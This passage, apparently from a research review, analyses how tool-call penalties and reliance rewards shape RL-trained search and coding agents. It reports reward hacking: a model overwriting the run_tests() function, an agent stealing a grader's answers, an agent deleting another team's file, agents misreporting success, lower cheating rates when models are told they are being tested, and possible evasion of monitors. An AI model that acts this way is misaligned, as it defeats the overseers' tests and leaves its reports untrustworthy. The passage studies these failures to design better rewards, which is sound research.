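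The swap test has a different weakness. It measures the agent's verdict, not its answer, so an agent can pass by recognising whether a passage is on topic. The agent could then cite the passage but answer from memory, and it would also get a high support score if its memory agreed with the passage. A test can catch this only by changing the fact in the passage and checking whether the answer changes.

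### Rewarding use only where search was needed

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents used what they retrieved. They took questions that agents had searched for and answered correctly, replaced the answer in the retrieved documents with a different name or value, and had the agents answer again. For a version of Search-R1 trained with a bonus for correct direct answers, only 4.9 percent of answers stayed the same with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.6 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. On short factual questions, these agents, which were trained mainly on correctness, rarely ignored what they had read.

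But the smaller agent made 3.28 searches per question, and the test altered every retrieved document that contained the answer, so it doesn't show that each search mattered. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a more precise test, which removes one document from one search and replays the rollout from that point. Testing all ten documents from each of three searches requires 30 replays, and doing that for every rollout in training would take a lot of compute.

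Cheng and colleagues avoid most of this cost by training two small classifiers on the agent's hidden states. One estimates b, the probability that the agent can answer correctly without searching. The other estimates d, the probability that its answer would change if the retrieved documents disappeared. A wrong answer earns 0.05, and a correct one earns

1 + 0.5 × b without a search

1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b) with a search, minus 0.02 if there was more than one

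| Chance of knowing the answer (b) | Direct answer | One search, result used (d = 1) | One search, result ignored (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

This removes the conflict in *Proof-of-Use*. The agent gets a much higher reward for using a result than for answering directly if it probably couldn't have answered alone, and a lower one if it probably could. The two rewards are equal when b is about 55 percent.

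The results support multiplying the two estimates. On 2Wiki, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained with both averaged 2.81 searches and 36.8 percent accuracy. Rewarding reliance whether or not the search was needed raised searches to 3.12 and lowered accuracy to 34.7 percent. Removing the reward for reliance lowered searches to 1.99 and accuracy to 35.4 percent. Credit for using results therefore encourages searching even in this design, though the extra searches seem to have helped a little.

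The classifiers quickly go out of date as the agent changes. After 150 training updates, the original classifier for d had an AUROC of about 0.6 and the one for b was no better than chance. The researchers refitted both every 25 updates, using real deletions and real attempts without search on 300 questions, which kept their AUROCs at about 0.88 and 0.79. A probe fitted once, like the one for When2Tool, might therefore fail as a training reward even if it works well on a fixed model.

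The agent's advantage over a simpler method disappeared when human reviewers checked whether evidence supported the answers. On 600 shared questions, 36.0 percent of this agent's answers were both correct and supported, compared with 35.5 percent for an agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge of evidence. The classifiers' main benefit may be avoiding the cost of the judge.

### Sensitivity to the wrong evidence

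Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, measure reliance on each search without replaying anything. The software takes the reasoning and query that the agent wrote after a search and calculates their probability twice, once normally and once with the retrieved text hidden from the model. The reward is

(log probability with the text − log probability without it) ÷ number of tokens

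A value of 0.7 means the retrieved text made each token about twice as likely, on average. A value near zero means the agent would probably have written the same thing anyway.

Used alone, this reward made a 7-billion-parameter agent respond more to both useful and useless text. Compared with training on the outcome alone, the share of rollouts that relied on supporting evidence rose from 21.9 to 48.5 percent, but the share that relied on irrelevant evidence also rose, from 11.3 to 28.9 percent. This may be because the agent could raise its reward by repeating phrases from any passage. With both rewards, reliance on supporting evidence reached 60.7 percent and reliance on irrelevant evidence fell to 9.1 percent.

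Even then, GPT-5.5 classed only 70.2 percent of the agent's correct rollouts as driven by evidence. This figure isn't directly comparable with the finding that about 95 percent of Search-R1's correct answers changed when the documents did, because the agents, questions and definitions differ. GPT-5.5 counted a rollout as driven by memory if the agent guessed first and searched only to confirm the guess. Such an agent's answer could still depend on the search, since the agent might have changed it if the results had contradicted the guess.

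### When a changed answer is a mistake

Tests that insert false facts into tool results treat a changed answer as a sign that the agent used the results. But an agent that knows the truth should sometimes reject the false fact. Yang and colleagues altered results from three kinds of tool and measured how often the false content reached the final answer.

| Tool | False content adopted | Adopted when the model knew the right answer |
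|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another AI model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These figures are averages over 14 models and cover plausible errors. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false search results. Models sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the false one. Telling models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

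Rewarding an agent for relying on tool results could make it even easier to mislead. After a "no" verdict, the swap test in *Proof-of-Use* rewards the agent for becoming more willing to call invented text helpful, as long as the text looks relevant. The researchers did not test whether their agent became easier to mislead.

Counting calls doesn't show whether an agent resisted a false result. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that an agent may respond to such a result by repeating the same computation or consulting the same unreliable source. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later calls may reveal the truth in one rollout but not in another, so two agents that give the same wrong answer may have had different chances to correct it. A fair test has to record what the agent could have known when it answered.

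Removing evidence avoids the risk of rewarding gullibility, because the agent has no false fact to accept. It also exposes a different failure, as *From Evidence to Action* reports that agents may act even when the researchers withhold the evidence that should have decided the action.

Such checks matter most on questions that a model can partly answer from memory. On harder questions, a correct answer is already good evidence that the agent used what it found. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some retrieved the key evidence and others didn't. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that didn't.

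## How can the penalties backfire or be gamed?

An agent can lower its penalty by dropping useless calls, but also by dropping useful ones, guessing, skipping checks, doing the same work in a form that the penalty doesn't count, or cheating on the test. Experiments have shown agents dropping useful calls and cheating on tests. The case for the other failures rests mostly on arithmetic and argument.

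### Too few calls

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* that an agent can learn to make fewer calls even when the reward includes no penalty for them. Their reward model has 3 billion parameters and scores each call in a rollout from 0 to 1. They trained it on labels from DeepSeek-R1, which gave a call 1 if it was both necessary and well executed, and 0 otherwise. In a sample of 100 rollouts, human annotators judged 89 percent of the necessity labels correct.

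The researchers then used the scores to train search agents. With GRPO, the obvious method is to pool the scores of all calls in a group and compare each call with the average. But later calls tend to score lower, because an early mistake carries over into later searches. Late calls therefore usually fall below the average, so training discourages long sequences of calls.

Suppose four rollouts each make a first call, and two of them go on to make a second.

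| Call | Score | Advantage, all calls pooled | Advantage, compared by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in two rollouts | 0.9 | +0.97 | +1 |
| First, in the other two | 0.8 | +0.24 | −1 |
| Second | 0.7 | −0.49 | +1 |
| Second | 0.5 | −1.94 | −1 |

When the scores are pooled, both second calls get a negative advantage, including the one that the reward model scored as fairly useful. Ma and colleagues instead compared first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. Across seven sets of questions, the agent trained this way averaged 2.72 calls and 42.5 percent accuracy, while the agent trained on pooled scores averaged 2.36 calls and 41.2 percent. (One caption attributes the call counts to PPO, but the comparison only makes sense for GRPO.) The agent trained on pooled scores made fewer calls on every set, so the difference in calls is clearer than the small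 difference in accuracy.

The new comparison can reward useless calls. Because the advantages at each position average zero, the best-scoring third call in a group gets a positive advantage even if all the third calls are useless.

Ma and colleagues also used PPO, which has no groups, and added each call's score to the reward with a weight of 0.05. This could lead the agent to make too many calls. When the score covered only how well a call was executed, a 3-billion-parameter agent made 3.96 calls per question, probably because every well-formed call earned some reward. Its accuracy was 31.1 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for an agent trained only on the outcome. Scoring only necessity reduced calls to 2.82 per question, but accuracy was still only 32.3 percent. Using both criteria resulted in 2.75 calls per question and 34.9 percent accuracy. However, raising the weight of this combined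 score from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, so even a good measure of useful calls can reduce accuracy if its weight is too high.

Explicit penalties can also push an agent into avoiding tools. Chen and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest early in training. An agent may then word its searches so badly that a search raises its chance of success by only three percentage points, even if it could later learn to search well enough to raise it by 40. A penalty of 0.05 outweighs the early gain. Once the agent stops searching, its rollouts contain no searches from which it could learn their value.

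This account is plausible, but Chen and colleagues don't compare early and late penalties directly. Delaying the penalty may also not be enough, since OTC's collapse on a 27-billion-parameter model came after 300 training steps.

One safeguard is a penalty for too few calls. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training on software, command-line and mathematics tasks, describes deducting 0.1 if an agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls. This encourages the agent to start working on a task, but the agent could meet the minimum with calls that do nothing.

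*RLVP* (2026) proposes four conditions for a penalty that doesn't make an agent passive:

- The penalty targets a specific action that a program can verify, not a lack of progress.
- The outcome reward remains the main reason to complete the task.
- The agent earns credit for the action it should take instead.
- The agent can find that action early in training and can't easily game it.

In an experiment with five random seeds, such a penalty reduced destructive actions to about a sixth of the level under outcome-only training. The agent issued more productive commands overall, so it had not simply stopped acting. A flat penalty per call meets these conditions poorly, because it applies to useful and useless calls alike and doesn't reward an alternative. A rule against repeating an identical command comes closer to meeting them.

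### Lucky guesses

Under OTC, one lucky answer without a tool lowers the target to zero, so every later call on the same question counts as surplus.

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of guessing an answer and a 90 percent chance of finding it with two searches. If two rollouts in each group answer without searching, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.9² = 19%

After the question comes up five times, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent. The damage depends on how the penalty is applied to the reward. The table compares OTC's factor with a rule that subtracts 0.5 for each extra call.

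| Expected reward | Guessing | Two searches, before a lucky guess | Two searches, after a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by OTC's factor | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Subtracting 0.5 per surplus call | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

If the penalty multiplies the reward, searching twice still yields six times as much as guessing, because guesses are usually wrong and a wrong answer gets no reward. Subtracting the penalty instead makes guessing the better choice. This would be true even if the penalty applied only to correct answers, since two deductions of 0.5 would reduce the reward for searching twice to 0.

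OTC's factor can't fall below 0.5 within its limit on calls, so guessing earns more than searching only if it is at least half as likely to succeed. That can happen with yes-or-no questions, where a guess earns 0.50 on average and four searches with a 90 percent chance of success earn 0.45. Steeper factors give less protection against guessing. With the exponential factor that Chen and colleagues use, in a group where 15 of 16 rollouts are right, a rollout with three surplus calls keeps only 11 percent of its reward. If it has a 90 percent chance of success, it earns about as much on average as a guess with a 10 percent chance.

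GRPO weakens the protection further. Suppose seven rollouts in a group search once and answer correctly, while the eighth guesses. Because only the eighth has a different reward, its advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however small the penalty for searching. On average, training therefore reinforces the guess if it is right more than half the time, even though guessing has the higher expected reward only if it is right more than 87 percent of the time. Training still strongly discourages a guess that is right 10 percent of the time, but it favors guessing a fact that the agent recalls correctly 60 percent of the time. The effect fades as guessing becomes more common, and with two guesses in the group, training no longer favors guessing at 60 percent accuracy.

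A simple safeguard is to lower the target only after repeated success without a call. If both rollouts that don't search had to be right, the chance of wrongly lowering the target would fall from 19 percent to 1 percent each time the question came up. CARE-PO's fixed budget also avoids the problem. No one has measured how often lucky guesses set the target in real training runs.

### Less checking

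A check usually confirms the agent's existing answer, so even a small penalty can outweigh the average reward gained from checking. Some judges discourage checking even more, such as the one in *Spurious Tool Use*, which is told to count double-checking as unnecessary.

It has been argued but not yet shown that penalties reduce checking. Experiments on OTC and HDPO measured accuracy and tool use, not how often an agent verified its work. Average accuracy would barely reveal a drop in checking, because a loss of a few points is within the variation between training runs. The damage would show up in tasks where a wrong action does much more harm than a wrong answer on a quiz. Thaman's benchmark tests for shortcuts that include skipping a verification step and tampering with evaluation code. A penalty on tool calls increases the incentive to skip verification.

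One response is to penalize unchecked errors more heavily. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains an AI judge that decides whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can give a verdict from the evidence it has or send another program, the probe, to inspect the computer first. Skipping the probe increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. The judge receives the lowest reward if it fails to reach a verdict.

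Take the following values, chosen for illustration:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.5 |

If the judge is right 98 percent of the time when it uses the probe, its average reward is 0.872. Skipping the probe gives a higher average reward only when the judge's confidence is already above 93.6 percent. With an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.1 for using the probe, that threshold would fall to 88 percent.

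These values also create a loophole. A judge that is 70 percent sure earns 0.40 on average by giving its verdict at once, but 0.48 if it first runs an uninformative probe, because running a probe halves the penalty for a wrong verdict. The only thing about probing that affects the reward is whether the judge did it at least once. Whether a judge would learn to exploit this loophole depends on the actual values and on how easily it can request an uninformative probe.

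Another response is to reward checking directly. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents to work with Atlassian's office software, for example by creating a page or a task. The reward gives credit for looking something up before creating anything, for making the correct change, and for an optional step of reading the result back to confirm it. It subtracts points for duplicate creations and for calls beyond a budget set for each scenario.

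Rewarding an agent for running a check doesn't ensure that it reads the result. Similarly, an agent could satisfy the judge that Wang and colleagues used by rerunning one test command. A stronger test would sometimes make the original action fail silently, then reward the agent only if it noticed and repaired the failure.

### Work that the penalty doesn't count

A penalty on the number of tool calls doesn't limit how much each call does. An agent with a code interpreter can write one script that downloads ten pages, and a simple counter will record one call. The agent could also join several shell commands into one call, or avoid a call by doing a long calculation in its reasoning instead of using a calculator.

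Such a shift is only a prediction. Agents do put several calls into one turn, as the recall-trained model in Dariani and colleagues' chemistry experiment seems to have done, but that model had no penalty to avoid. CARE-PO's results are some evidence against a large shift into reasoning, because the amount of text its 9-billion-parameter agent processed fell by even more than its number of calls. But much of that text consists of tool results that the model rereads at every step, so its own reasoning could have grown while the total fell.

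Abdelaziz and colleagues block one version of packing by counting calls instead of steps, so three simultaneous calls count as three. Their budget counts the reference solution's calls the same way, so an agent that copies a solution with three simultaneous calls isn't penalized. Counting calls doesn't help with a script that performs ten searches inside a single call. A necessity judge would have trouble with the script too, because a single verdict has to cover both the one search the agent needed and the nine it didn't.

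Packing ten requests into one script is an improvement if the designer mainly wants to avoid waiting for ten separate responses, but it saves no money if a search provider charges for each request. A penalty on the resource itself, such as requests, seconds or tokens, would fit the designer's purpose better than a penalty on calls. Measuring all of these before and after training would also show whether the agent had shifted work from one to another.

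### Cheating that takes few calls

Penalties on tool calls don't address cheating on the test, which may require no calls. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. Because of a flaw in the environment, the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

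The prompt didn't mention that the model could replace the tests, and before training the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without a safeguard, it discovered this flaw within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By the end of training, it cheated on 79 percent of evaluation problems, and on another 14 percent it gave a correct solution but still replaced the tests. Some of its replacement tests returned without checking anything, while others printed values or tested only easy cases.

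The researchers then added monitors that flagged cheating during training, and compared penalizing flagged rollouts with screening them out. The penalty cancelled the reward for a correct answer. Screening removed the rollout from the update, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. They ran each combination three times.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating near zero and screening kept it to 0.9 percent. The models trained with the penalty and with screening both solved more problems than one trained in an environment without the flaw. Screening worked less well because it left in the training data solutions that were correct but also replaced the tests, and this behavior became more common.

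Imperfect monitors gave less reliable results. When the researchers made one monitor wrong 10 percent of the time, one of the three penalized runs learned to cheat. A probe of the model's hidden states was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet no run penalized with it learned to cheat. An AI judge's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, though it still caught 85 to 95 percent of the cheating. Penalties based on the judge gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to cheat. Both methods made the model noticeably worse at programming because the judge flagged so many honest solutions.

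The failure of the 90-percent monitor comes down to arithmetic. A wrong but well-formatted answer earned 0.5, and an accepted answer earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of cheating and reduces the reward to 0.5 each time, cheating earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than an honest failure earns. To remove the incentive, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the share of cheating that the monitor catches. Here the threshold is 3 ÷ 0.9 = 3.33, but the researchers used a penalty of 3. This calculation assumes that the monitor never flags an honest failure, and the threshold would be higher if it did. A larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags an honest success.

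The model may also have learned to evade the monitors. The AI judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one run the answers grew far longer than usual while cheating went undetected. In runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. There were too few such runs to show that evasion caused the fall.

Qwen3-4B wrote single answers without tools, so a per-call penalty would have treated its honest and dishonest solutions alike. When an agent uses tools, the penalty can favor cheating. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, o3's two-call theft of the grader's answers would receive a reward of 0.90, while the honest eight-call solution would receive 0.60. If a group contains three of these honest solutions and one theft, GRPO gives the theft an advantage of +1.73, however small the penalty.

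The claim that call penalties make cheating more common in practice is still a prediction. Researchers could test it directly by training agents in the same flawed environment with and without the penalty. In the meantime, repairing the environment is a better defense than adjusting the penalty, since Thaman's repairs removed most exploits without reducing task success.

### How often current agents cheat

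Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models, giving agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measuring how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from this test, including the figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

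| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test also counts shortcuts other than tampering with a grader. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A call penalty might encourage this sort of shortcut, since finding out who needs a file takes more calls than deleting it. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

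A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempted models to take a shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt added that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same addition lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes a few days' work and calls its results very tentative. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although the two tie in Gray Swan's test.

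Cheating rates also depend on what agents learn about which work will be accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, when the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Other agents rarely cheated alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and 34 percent cheated even after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A monitor that rejects cheating may therefore not stop it from spreading if other agents can read the record.

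There is less evidence from ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the whole set as converted.

Users complain about wasted effort as well as cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labeled 84 as excessive exploration and 45 as test tampering. The reports are unverified and can't be used to estimate how often each behavior occurs, and users are more likely to notice a slow agent than a weakened test.

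### A penalized reward is still a proxy

A penalty can correct one wrong ranking of policies and create another. Suppose a lean policy makes two calls per question and gets 80 percent of questions right, a spamming policy makes ten calls and gets 84 percent right, and a guessing policy makes no calls and gets 50 percent right. If the designer considers each call as bad as losing 0.02 correct answers, the lean policy is worth 0.76 per question, the spamming policy 0.64, and the guessing policy 0.50.

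The next table shows what each policy earns in training under different penalties.

| Penalty per call | Lean | Spamming | Guessing | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.50 | Spamming |
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | Lean |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.50 | Lean |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.16 | 0.50 | Guessing |

Without a penalty, spamming earns more reward than the lean policy, which is the reversal in the definition of a hackable reward. Any penalty above 0.005 corrects this. Above 0.034, guessing earns more than spamming, although the designer prefers spamming. This second reversal does little harm as long as training finds the lean policy, which still earns the most. Above 0.15, guessing also earns more than the lean policy, and training to the highest reward would lower accuracy by 30 points. The accuracy that a small model lost under OTC with PPO, and HDPO's decline at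 its highest weight, may be milder cases of the same error.

In this example, a penalty of exactly 0.02 matches the designer's values, so it leaves nothing to exploit. Real tasks have no such exact penalty, because the harm from a call varies and the score for a correct answer is only an estimate of what the user wanted. For example, a repeated search wastes money, but a check before a refund may save it.

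The safe range of penalties also changes with the task. Suppose that on harder questions the lean policy needs ten calls to get 40 percent right, while guessing gets 5 percent right. The designer still values searching more, at 0.20 compared with 0.05 for guessing. But guessing earns more reward at any penalty above 0.035, so the penalty of 0.05 that favored the lean policy on easier questions makes the agent guess on harder ones.

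A policy that uses its only call to overwrite the tests, and so passes every time, ranks above the lean policy however large the penalty is. With a penalty of c per call, the first policy earns 1 − c and the lean policy earns 0.80 − 2c.
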